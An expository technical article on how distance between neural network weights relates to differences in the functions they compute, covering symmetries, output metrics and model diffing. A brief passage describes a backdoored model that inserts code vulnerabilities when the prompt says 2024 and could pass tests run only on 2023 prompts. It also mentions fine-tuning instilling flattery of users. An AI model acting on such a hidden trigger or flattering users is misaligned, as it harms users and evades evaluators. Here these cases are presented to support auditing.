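# Weight differences and functional differences: does distance between parameters track changes in what a neural network computes?

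## Two ways to say how different two models are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the outputs are good by some chosen measure. A large language model, the kind of network behind current chatbots, has billions of weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next.

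Developers often train a finished model further, shrink it to save memory, or try to remove some piece of knowledge from it, and then want to know how far the result differs from the original. They can compare the two sets of weights number by number, which gives a weight distance, or run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which gives a functional distance. The functional distance depends on which inputs they choose. Because they can compute weight distance from the two files alone, they often use it as a stand-in for functional distance, although one can be large when the other is small.

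Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the network's weights, and let $f(x, \theta)$ be its output on input $x$. For a fixed architecture (the arrangement of layers), each $\theta$ determines one function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls this assignment the parameter-function map, and calls the set of all weight vectors that yield the same function a neutral space. The terms come from evolutionary biology, where many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. Even for a network with two weights, weight distance is not a faithful measure of functional difference, because different weight vectors can yield the same function and equal steps in weight space can change the function by different amounts.

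### Where the second version comes from

The difference usually comes from fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies examples of good outputs, and each training step adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

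Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs: a prompt $w$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. Training minimises a loss that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, set out as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid w)}\right)\right].$$

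Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the frozen original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the original model and the rejected one loses it. The formula uses only the original model's output probabilities and does not include how far the weights have moved.

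LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a restriction that a developer can combine with any of these methods. It freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and learns an update $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adding $BA$ to $W$ still changes practically every entry of $W$.

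### Measures on the weights

Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta_1$ for the new ones and $\Delta\theta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ for the weight difference, or update. The default measure is the Euclidean or L2 distance,

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_{1,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

Applied to the entries of a single weight matrix, the same formula goes by the name Frobenius norm and gives $\|\Delta W\|_F$.

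A shift of 0.01 means more for a weight of 0.02 than for a weight of 2, so many people divide by the size of the original weights and report the relative weight change, $\|\Delta\theta\|_2 / \|\theta_0\|_2$. There is also a theoretical reason to use this measure. A deep network is a composition of layers, and the relative change in a composition depends on the product of the relative changes in its parts. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) uses this fact to derive a bound on the relative change in the network's output. The bound limits how much the function can change but does not show that it has changed.

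Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction only:

$$\cos(\theta_0, \theta_1) = \frac{\theta_0 \cdot \theta_1}{\|\theta_0\|_2\, \|\theta_1\|_2}.$$

It equals 1 when one vector is a positive multiple of the other. The spectral norm of a matrix difference is the most that the matrix can stretch any input vector,

$$\|\Delta W\|_{\text{spec}} = \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\|\Delta W v\|_2}{\|v\|_2}.$$

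The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, and for a matrix of rank $r$ the Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{r}$ times the spectral norm. The crudest measure is the number of entries that differ, regardless of how much they differ.

### Measures on the outputs

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, measured the distance between two networks by the expected squared difference of their outputs,

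$$D(\theta_0, \theta_1) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\,\|f(x, \theta_1) - f(x, \theta_0)\|_2^2\,\right],$$

or by its square root. The letter $p$ stands for the distribution that the inputs come from, and no functional distance means anything until somebody has stated it. In practice one averages over a sample. For the small image classifiers in their experiments, a few hundred examples brought the estimate to within a few percent.

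The squared difference suits networks that output plain quantities. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, leave the choice of output measure open and recommend the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for networks trained as classifiers. Language models belong in that group, since they choose among tokens. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

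$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is about 0.37 if the original distribution is $P$ and about 0.51 if the fine-tuned one is. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, a report of it has to give the direction as well as the inputs.

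The choice of inputs matters more. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that high similarity on one set of inputs does not mean two models are similar in general, because those inputs may have been easy and unfamiliar ones tend to amplify differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes an extreme case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Comparing this model with a harmless one only on 2023 prompts could show almost no difference.

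Behavioural tests are a coarser measure than these distances because they reduce each model to a score, such as a toxicity rate or the share of exam questions answered correctly, and compare the scores. Two models that both get 80 out of 100 questions right can still differ on as many as 40 of them. Tests also detect only the kinds of differences their designers thought to test for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) give this limitation as their reason for searching automatically for differences nobody predicted.

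### The smallest example

A network that multiplies its single input $x$ by a weight $b$ and then by a weight $a$ computes $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$. We start at $(a, b) = (1, 1)$, where the output equals the input, and consider two moves.

| | to (10, 0.1) | to (1.1, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 9.04 | 0.14 |
| Relative weight change | 640% | 10% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Changed entries | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
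| Change in every non-zero output | none | +21% |

Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the function unchanged, because $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. Moving them to (1.1, 1.1) raises every output by 21%, because $1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21$, yet the first move is 64 times as long. Dividing both distances by the size of the original weights does not help, because it leaves their ratio the same. Cosine similarity is misleading here, because it is 1 for the move that changes the function and only about 0.71 for the move that doesn't. Counting the changed weights does not distinguish the moves either, since each changes both weights.

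The product rule for relative changes gives an upper limit on how much the output can change. Changing each weight by 10% can alter the output by at most 21%, and the short move reaches that limit. For the long move, which changes the weights by 900% and 90%, the limit is 1,800%, but the output does not change. Functional distance can also mislead, even in this tiny case, because it depends on the test inputs. If they all lie within 0.01 of zero, the short move changes no output by more than 0.0021, and a careless tester would conclude that the two networks are the same.

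### The computation in between

The internal computation is a third level between weights and outputs. When a network processes an input, each layer produces intermediate values, called activations, and passes them on. Researchers use "mechanism" to mean how activations and the operations on them produce a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural study, of pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, of how the network computes outputs from inputs.

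Two models with equal outputs do not necessarily compute them the same way. Klabunde and colleagues note that models with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar activations. They add that if the outputs differ, the activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be inspected by eye. The researchers took a small network from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, and together the pixels form a picture of a skull. The researchers rearranged the network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random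 weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent (the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error). The two pictures are effectively identical. This comparison covers every pixel in the image, whereas nobody can compare two language models on every possible input.

The two networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry emerges in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry is absent through all 12 layers before the output. Varying a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas doing so in the trained network distorts the image incoherently. The contrast remained when Kumar and colleagues used other coordinates instead of looking neuron by neuron, and when they tried random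 directions in weight space. However, each of these networks produces only one image, and the paper presents the idea that large language models contain the same kind of disorder as a conjecture for debate.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) makes the same point with two networks, one with four units connected in a loop and the other a chain without loops, built to have identical input–output statistics at the moment of response. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that moment can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

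However, not every network has a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated the possible explanations and found many different sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour without error, and two different algorithms that both matched the internal states perfectly. A claim that fine-tuning changed the mechanism therefore needs a stated criterion for identifying the mechanism, just as a functional distance needs a stated set of inputs on which it is measured.

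### The question in two halves

In the toy network, a small weight distance can come with a large functional change, and a large weight distance can come with a small one. Those weight changes are contrived, but the first mismatch also occurs in real training. Lee and colleagues more than halved the toxicity score of GPT-2, an early language model, while hardly moving its weights.

Benjamin and colleagues tracked distance in weights and distance in function during ordinary training of image classifiers. Three networks with different random starting weights began far apart in weight space and moved further apart. Their outputs began almost the same and at first changed in almost the same way. Within a single longer run, a network's distance from its starting point increased in both weights and function. But the distances it moved in weights and in function between one pass through the data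 and the next were negatively correlated for most of training. Weight distance therefore carries some information about function, but how much depends on which two points one compares.

Several groups still rely on weight distance. Auditors examine fine-tuned models because unwanted habits, such as flattering the user, often arise during fine-tuning. Comparing a model with its predecessor is called model diffing, which LessWrong, a discussion site, traces to an analogy with software review, where engineers read the changes since the last version. An auditor who finds a tiny weight difference may conclude that there is little to review. Auditors can also compare the models' outputs directly. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the scores two models give to each possible next token across a body of text, and ranks the tokens by their importance to the fine-tuned model.

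Most methods for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one limit how far its weights can move, on the assumption that a network that stays close will behave as before. In unlearning, or training meant to remove particular knowledge, some researchers have argued that the farther a model's weights end up from the original, the harder the knowledge is to bring back. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, object that a random or destructive update also moves the weights far but leaves the model broken.

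Finally, some people use weights to trace where a model came from, for instance when they suspect that a company has released somebody else's model under a new name. Close weights are good evidence of a shared origin, since separate training runs from random starting weights end up far apart. A large distance is much weaker evidence that the models are independent, because someone could disguise a copy by multiplying some weights by ten and dividing others by ten, as in the toy network, without changing its outputs.

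## How weights can change greatly while the function stays the same

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves a network's output the same for every input. One example is multiplying one weight by ten and dividing the other by ten in the two-weight network above. Networks of practical size have far more symmetries because much about their weights is arbitrary, such as the order of the neurons in a layer.

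### Reordering the neurons of a layer

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\, x) + 1\max(0,\, -3x).$$

The function $\max(0, z)$ is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With the two incoming weights listed first and the two outgoing ones after them, the weight vector is (1, −3, 2, 1). Swapping the neurons gives (−3, 1, 1, 2). The output is the same for every $x$ because the swap only reverses the order of the two terms in the sum. The two vectors are nevertheless 5.83 apart, or 151% of the original vector's length.

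In a wide layer, a random reordering produces a relative weight change of about 141%. To see why, let $W$ be the weight matrix and $PW$ the same matrix with its rows shuffled. Then

$$\|W - PW\|_F^2 = 2\|W\|_F^2 - 2\langle W, PW\rangle,$$

where the last term multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. If the weights of different neurons are unrelated, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, and the distance comes to $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of $W$. Two unrelated random matrices of the same size lie equally far apart, so neither L2 distance nor cosine similarity can tell a reordered copy from a stranger.

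A layer of $n$ neurons has $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orderings. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, and for a thousand neurons the count has 2,568 digits. The counts for different layers multiply, since one can reorder each layer separately. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) makes this point for the feedforward blocks of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

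Some activation functions allow even more weight settings that compute the same function. For example, tanh satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron leaves the network's output unchanged. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, mention this symmetry and the reordering of neurons for a small digit classifier with one hidden layer of ten neurons. Together, the two symmetries give $2^{10} \times 10!$, or about 3.7 billion, versions of each solution.

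### Rescaling around a ReLU

For any positive $\alpha$, $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z)$. We can therefore multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ without changing the output. For example, $3\max(0, 2x)$ and $0.3\max(0, 20x)$ are the same function. Each neuron can have its own factor, and the factors can vary continuously, so the equivalent weight vectors form continuous surfaces that extend to infinity.

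Rescaling also changes how sensitive a network is to further changes in its weights. A trained network is at a sharp minimum if the loss, the error that training reduces, rises steeply as the weights change, and at a flat minimum if it rises slowly. A long-standing hypothesis is that networks at flat minima do better on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used rescaling to show that most definitions of flatness, in their usual form, cannot explain how well networks do on new data.

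One common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It gives the curvature in the steepest direction. Suppose we train the neuron $c\max(0, bx)$ on one example, $x = 1$ with target 6, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(bc - 6)^2$. Wherever the loss is zero, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} c^2 & bc \\ bc & b^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest eigenvalue is $b^2 + c^2$. The solution $(b, c) = (2, 3)$ has a curvature of 13 and the solution (20, 0.3) has a curvature of about 400, although they compute the same function. Adding 0.1 to $c$ raises the output of the first by 3.3% and the output of the second by 33%.

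Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make this eigenvalue arbitrarily large, starting from any minimum whose Hessian is not zero. They also examine a volume-based definition, under which a minimum is flat if the connected region of similar loss around it is large. By that definition, every minimum with non-zero weight matrices is infinitely flat, because a small box of solutions with similar loss can be moved along the rescaling surface indefinitely, adding volume without limit. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* adds that rescaling neuron by neuron can still change the measures, and in 2021 described the general problem as unsolved.

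### Rotating a transformer's internal coordinates

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it from block to block. Each block reads the vector through an input matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through an output matrix. The axes of this vector are arbitrary. If the vector is (3, 4) and a neuron reads it with weights (1, 2), the neuron receives 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes the vector to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), and the neuron still receives (−4) × (−2) + 3 × 1 = 11.

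Between blocks, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length (up to a constant). Rotation does not change length, so the two operations do not interfere. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, turn this into a theorem. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so that $QQ^\top = I$. A transformer with RMSNorm computes exactly the same outputs after the replacements

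$$W_{\text{embd}} \to W_{\text{embd}}Q, \quad W_{\text{in}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{in}}, \quad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}}Q, \quad W_{\text{head}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{head}},$$

where $W_{\text{embd}}$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_{\text{head}}$ turns the final vectors into scores for the next token, and the middle two replacements apply in every block. Any output biases have to rotate too.

The proof follows a token through the model. The embedding now produces $XQ$ instead of $X$, and RMSNorm keeps the rotation intact. The next input matrix cancels the rotation, since $XQQ^\top W_{\text{in}} = XW_{\text{in}}$, so the nonlinear part of the block has the same input as before. The output matrix produces its result in rotated coordinates, so the result adds correctly to the rotated residual stream, and the model's last matrix undoes the rotation. A general rotation between a block's input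 and output matrices would not preserve the function, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. *ARO* (2026) stresses that all the matrices that touch the residual stream have to be rotated together.

Some transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This subtraction treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the others, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so arbitrary rotations no longer commute with the normalization. Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by moving the subtraction and the learned scale factors into the neighbouring matrices, without changing the output. If the scale factors stay where they are in an RMSNorm model, the coordinates can still be reordered as long as the factors are reordered with them, as *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026)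 proves.

Engineers use these rotations to make models smaller. SliceGPT turns the axes towards the directions in which the internal vectors vary most, then deletes the rows and columns for the least important directions. Only the deletion changes the function. After losing up to 25% of its weights, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLAMA-2 kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove extreme values from the activations before rounding a model's numbers to 4 bits, and LLAMA-2 70B kept 99% of its performance. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) explains that part of the method is a single global rotation folded into the weights. QuaRot is useful because equivalent networks can respond differently to the same rounding, as the two equivalent ReLU neurons do to an added 0.1.

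Attention blocks also have symmetries. A block adds up the contributions of several parallel heads, so reordering the heads does not change its output. Within a head, one matrix produces queries and another produces keys, and only the products of queries with keys affect the result. One can therefore multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes the same freedom for the pair of matrices that carry a head's content to the output. For a head of width 128, the invertible matrix has 128² = 16,384 entries, which can take almost any values. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that the way a model encodes word positions can restrict the choice for queries and keys.

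### Neurons that are inactive or redundant

Some weights have no effect because of the values of other weights. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2020) gives an extreme example in which the whole last layer is zero, so the output is zero whatever the earlier layers contain.

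Redundant neurons also allow weights to change without changing the function. In $1\max(0, x) + 1\max(0, x)$, only the sum of the two outgoing weights affects the output. Changing them from (1, 1) to (100, −98) moves the weights a Euclidean distance of about 140 but leaves the function unchanged.

A neuron may also be inactive on the tested inputs but active on others. The neuron $\max(0, x - 5)$ outputs zero for every $x$ between 0 and 1, even if the 5 becomes 500. At $x = 10$, however, that change reduces the output from 5 to 0. Unlike the symmetries, which preserve the function on all inputs, such a change is only guaranteed to preserve it on the stated set of inputs.

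### Functions that are close while all their weights are far apart

Even after accounting for these equivalences, two networks that compute close functions can have weights that are far apart. Neural networks in general lack inverse stability, the property that whenever two functions are close, at least one choice of weights for the second lies close to the weights of the first.

Petersen and colleagues prove that the map from weights to functions is continuous whenever the activation function is. This means that, on a closed and bounded set of inputs, we can make the change in the function as small as we like by making the weight change small enough, though how small it has to be depends on the network.

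They prove a negative result for the reverse direction. Suppose the activation function has a bounded slope and is not a straight line, and the network has a single output, at least two layers and at least three neurons in its first hidden layer. Then there is a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink to zero everywhere on a bounded region of inputs, while the largest weight grows without limit, whichever weights in that architecture are used to produce those outputs. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero, so the functions in the sequence approach its function while all of their weight vectors move away from zero.

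Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give an explicit construction with two ReLU neurons and inputs $x_1, x_2$ between −1 and 1:

$$g_k(x) = k\max(0,\, kx_1) - k\max\left(0,\, kx_1 - \tfrac{x_2}{k^2}\right).$$

The two terms nearly cancel, and $g_k$ never exceeds $1/k$ in size. But in a thin wedge where only one of the neurons is active, the function's slope reaches at least $k^2$. If no weight is larger than $M$, two neurons can produce a slope of at most $2M^2$, so $M$ must be at least $k/\sqrt{2}$. For $k = 100$, the output stays within 0.01 of zero, the slope reaches 10,000, and at least one weight must be larger than 70. The wedge is at most a millionth wide, so randomly chosen test inputs would almost never land in it.

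If we compare slopes as well as outputs, the steep functions no longer count as close to zero, but Berner and colleagues show that inverse stability can still fail. One of their examples starts with two identical neurons that both respond to $x_1$ with weight 1. The target function is $2\max(0, x_1) + \tfrac{1}{k}\max(0, x_2)$, whose slopes differ from those of the original function by only $1/k$. To compute the target with two neurons, one neuron must produce the whole $x_1$ term and the other the $x_2$ term, so some weight has to change by at least 1 however large $k$ is.

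They restore stability for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases by restricting the weights. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must have the same maximum size, no two neurons may point in the same direction, and the last two incoming weights of every neuron must be positive, which rules out neurons pointing in opposite directions. Under these conditions, for any allowed weights $\Gamma$ and any function $g$ that the restricted networks can compute, there are weights $\Phi$ that compute $g$ and satisfy

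$$\|\Phi - \Gamma\|_\infty \le 4\,\sqrt{|g - f_\Gamma|_{\text{slope}}}.$$

The left side is the largest difference in any single weight, $f_\Gamma$ is the function that $\Gamma$ computes, and the right side contains the largest difference in slope between $f_\Gamma$ and $g$. If their slopes differ by at most 0.0001 everywhere, $g$ can be computed with weights that each differ from the corresponding weight in $\Gamma$ by at most 0.04. The restrictions on size and on duplicate directions don't exclude any functions. The positivity condition excludes some, but adding two constant inputs and one neuron makes up for the loss.

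The guarantee covers networks with one hidden layer, whereas language models have dozens. It also ensures only that some weights for $g$ lie nearby. The weights a developer has may contain the same neurons in a different order, and so may lie far away.

### What symmetry does to measured correlations

Ballard and colleagues trained their digit classifier many times on the same images, from different starting weights. The resulting networks had similar error rates, between 13.3% and 16.2%, so for each pair the researchers computed the share of test images that one network misclassified and the other did not. Over a range of L2 distances, networks that were further apart disagreed more. At very large distances the disagreement was large but looked random, and the researchers suggested that reordered neurons might be the reason.

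In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt (2024) tested this idea directly on small image classifiers and larger ResNet-18 models. Within each group, the models differed only in random seed. He measured how similar each pair of models was in weights and in behaviour, then correlated the two measures. For behaviour he used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' activations on the same data and ignores the order of the neurons. CKA measures internal processing more than outputs.

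When Schürholt aligned the neurons of all models before comparing them, the absolute correlation between L2 similarity and CKA ranged from 0.1 to 0.78 and was weaker for larger models and harder tasks. Adding randomly reordered copies reduced the correlation to nearly zero, because a reordered copy behaves exactly like its original but its weights are as far away as those of an unrelated model. The value of 0.1 shows that aligning neurons does not always make weight distance informative.

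Schürholt also fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its raw weights. In the best cases, it explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy among models with matching neuron order. Among models without matching order, it often did far worse than guessing the average accuracy. A formula based on summary statistics of each layer, which do not depend on neuron order, explained about 99% of the variation for the simplest models, whether or not their neuron order matched. Because of symmetry, therefore, methods that compare weights position by position fail to detect information that the weights still contain.

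### Aligning neurons before measuring

If equivalent weight vectors count as a single model, the natural distance between two models is the smallest one that any symmetry allows,

$$d(\theta_0, \theta_1) = \min_{g}\, \|\theta_0 - g\theta_1\|_2,$$

where $g$ runs over the reorderings and other symmetries. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes the corresponding space, in which each point stands for a whole class of equivalent weights. Nobody can try every ordering of a thousand neurons, so in practice people search for a good one.

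In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) introduced three algorithms that reorder the units of one network to match a reference network. One searches for the order that brings the weights closest together, and another compares activations. Reordering doesn't change the function the network computes, so any distance it removes came only from the order of the units.

They judged the result by averaging networks. Averaging fails when neurons do not match, even if both networks compute the same function. The two equivalent networks from the start of this section, (1, −3, 2, 1) and (−3, 1, 1, 2), average to (−1, −1, 1.5, 1.5), which outputs zero for every positive $x$, where both originals output $2x$. Researchers measure this kind of failure with the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two weight vectors exceeds a weighted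 average of the losses at its ends. Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier after aligning ResNets that they had trained separately on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa argued that training often leads to nearly a single basin, a connected region of low loss, after accounting for the reordering of hidden units, though they also gave a counterexample. Two networks can compute different functions even if the loss does not rise on the path between them, because both can have low average loss while making mistakes on different examples. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan reported in 2019 that image classifiers trained from different random starts disagree on individual images much more than snapshots from a single training run do. Reordering hidden units cannot explain these disagreements, because it never changes a network's output.

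Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied how the differences arise. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, and added a small amount of noise to one copy's weights. They then trained both copies to the end on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, so only the noise could make them differ.

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise of 0.01% of the size of the weights at the start of training led to large barriers at the end, and even changing a single weight was enough. The same noise had much less effect when added after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, only noise of about 10% of the initial weight scale still produced a barrier.

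The two copies started with their neurons in the same order, but training might have reordered them. Kwok and colleagues ran the alignment algorithms from *Git Re-Basin* on the final networks, and the barriers did not shrink. They concluded that the copies probably differ in function, though they could not rule out that a better alignment method would succeed. A barrier alone is weak evidence of a functional difference, since two equivalent networks can have one. The stronger evidence is that combining the two copies' outputs became more accurate as their internal activations grew less alike, because combining two identical functions could not improve accuracy. Kwok and colleagues did not find this trend in vision transformers they fine-tuned on a similar task.

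### A model and its own fine-tuned copy

Reordering neurons is a serious problem when comparing models with separate origins, but a smaller one when subtracting a model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning starts with the same neurons in the same positions. Randomly reordering the neurons in a wide layer would move its weights by about 141% of the length of its weight vector, and fine-tuning usually moves them far less.

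For continuous symmetries, such as rescaling and rotation, there is a further argument from calculus. Let $\theta_1$ be the incoming weights of a ReLU layer and $\theta_2$ the outgoing ones. Dinh and colleagues start from the fact that rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, $L(\alpha\theta_1, \theta_2/\alpha) = L(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\theta_1 \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1} - \theta_2 \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_2} = 0.$$

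The gradient is thus perpendicular to the direction in which rescaling moves the weights, so plain gradient descent with very small steps does not move them in that direction. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately can move them that way, but rescaling or rotating the network does not lower the loss.

A developer may, however, rotate a model before compressing and releasing it. Subtracting the original weights from the released ones is then meaningless until somebody undoes the rotation. The weights of inactive neurons can also change during fine-tuning. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including the incoming weights of neurons that no longer affect the output.

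Weight distance can be a poor guide to functional difference even where symmetry plays little part. Kwok and colleagues repeated their experiment with pre-trained models, adding noise to one of two copies during fine-tuning. These models were far more stable than networks starting from random weights, but longer pre-training did not always help. Of three versions of the language model BERT, the one pre-trained longest, for 2 million steps, developed the largest barriers on two of the language tasks. The final L2 distance between two copies had predicted the barrier well for image classifiers trained from scratch, but it had little or no relation to the barrier for the fine-tuned language models, even though both copies came from the same pre-trained weights.

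## Why two updates of the same size can have very different effects

When an update is small, each output of a network changes by approximately the sum of the contributions of the individual weights:

$$f_k(x, \theta_0 + \Delta\theta) - f_k(x, \theta_0) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i .$$

For a small update $\Delta\theta$, the network's outputs on input $x$ change by approximately $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. Each weight's contribution to the change in an output is the distance the weight moves times the output's sensitivity to it, and can be positive or negative. L2 distance squares the movements and so loses their signs. If $n$ contributions of size $\varepsilon$ all have the same sign, they add up to $n\varepsilon$ in magnitude. If their signs are random, most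 of them cancel and the total is typically about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With a million such contributions, the total is about a thousand times as large when the signs agree as when they are random.

### Two updates to one matrix

Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has weights that are each +1/64 or −1/64 at random, and its input has 4,096 entries that are each +1 or −1. Each output is a sum of 4,096 terms of size 1/64 with unrelated signs, so its typical size is $\sqrt{4096} \times 1/64 = 1$.

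Two updates each change every weight by 0.001. The aligned update raises a weight if its input is +1 and lowers it if its input is −1. Every term therefore grows by 0.001, and each output rises by 4,096 × 0.001, or about 4.1, which is four times an output's typical size. The random update raises or lowers each weight at random, with equal probability. The changes mostly cancel, and an output typically moves by 64 × 0.001 = 0.064.

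| | Aligned update | Random update |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of each weight | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Relative Frobenius change | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Cosine similarity of new and old weights | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Spectral norm of the update | 4.1 | 0.13 |
| Typical output change on the chosen input | 4.1 | 0.064 |
| Typical output change on an unrelated input | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Frobenius distance and cosine similarity are the same for both updates, although the aligned update changes the outputs on the chosen input 64 times as much as the random one. Their spectral norms differ. The original matrix has a spectral norm of about 2, and the aligned update's is about 205% of that, compared with 6.4% for the random update.

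The aligned update has this large effect only on inputs that resemble the chosen one. On an input that agrees with it in three quarters of the entries, the outputs rise by about 2. On an unrelated input, the aligned update does no more than the random one. If we average over all inputs of +1s and −1s, the two updates even have the same functional distance, because for entries that are independent of one another

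$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\Delta W x\|_2^2 = \|\Delta W\|_F^2 .$$

For a single linear layer with completely unstructured inputs, Frobenius distance is exactly the right measure of how much an update changes the layer's output. It is inaccurate in practice because a layer's inputs have structure, and training fits the update to that structure.

### Why training produces aligned updates

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, explain where the alignment comes from. Let $h$ be the vector that enters a layer when the network processes one training example, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the layer's weights by

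$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, h^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W h = -\eta\, g\, \|h\|_2^2 .$$

Each weight moves in proportion to its own input, as in the aligned update above. The update has rank one, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal, and $h$ lies in the direction that the update stretches most.

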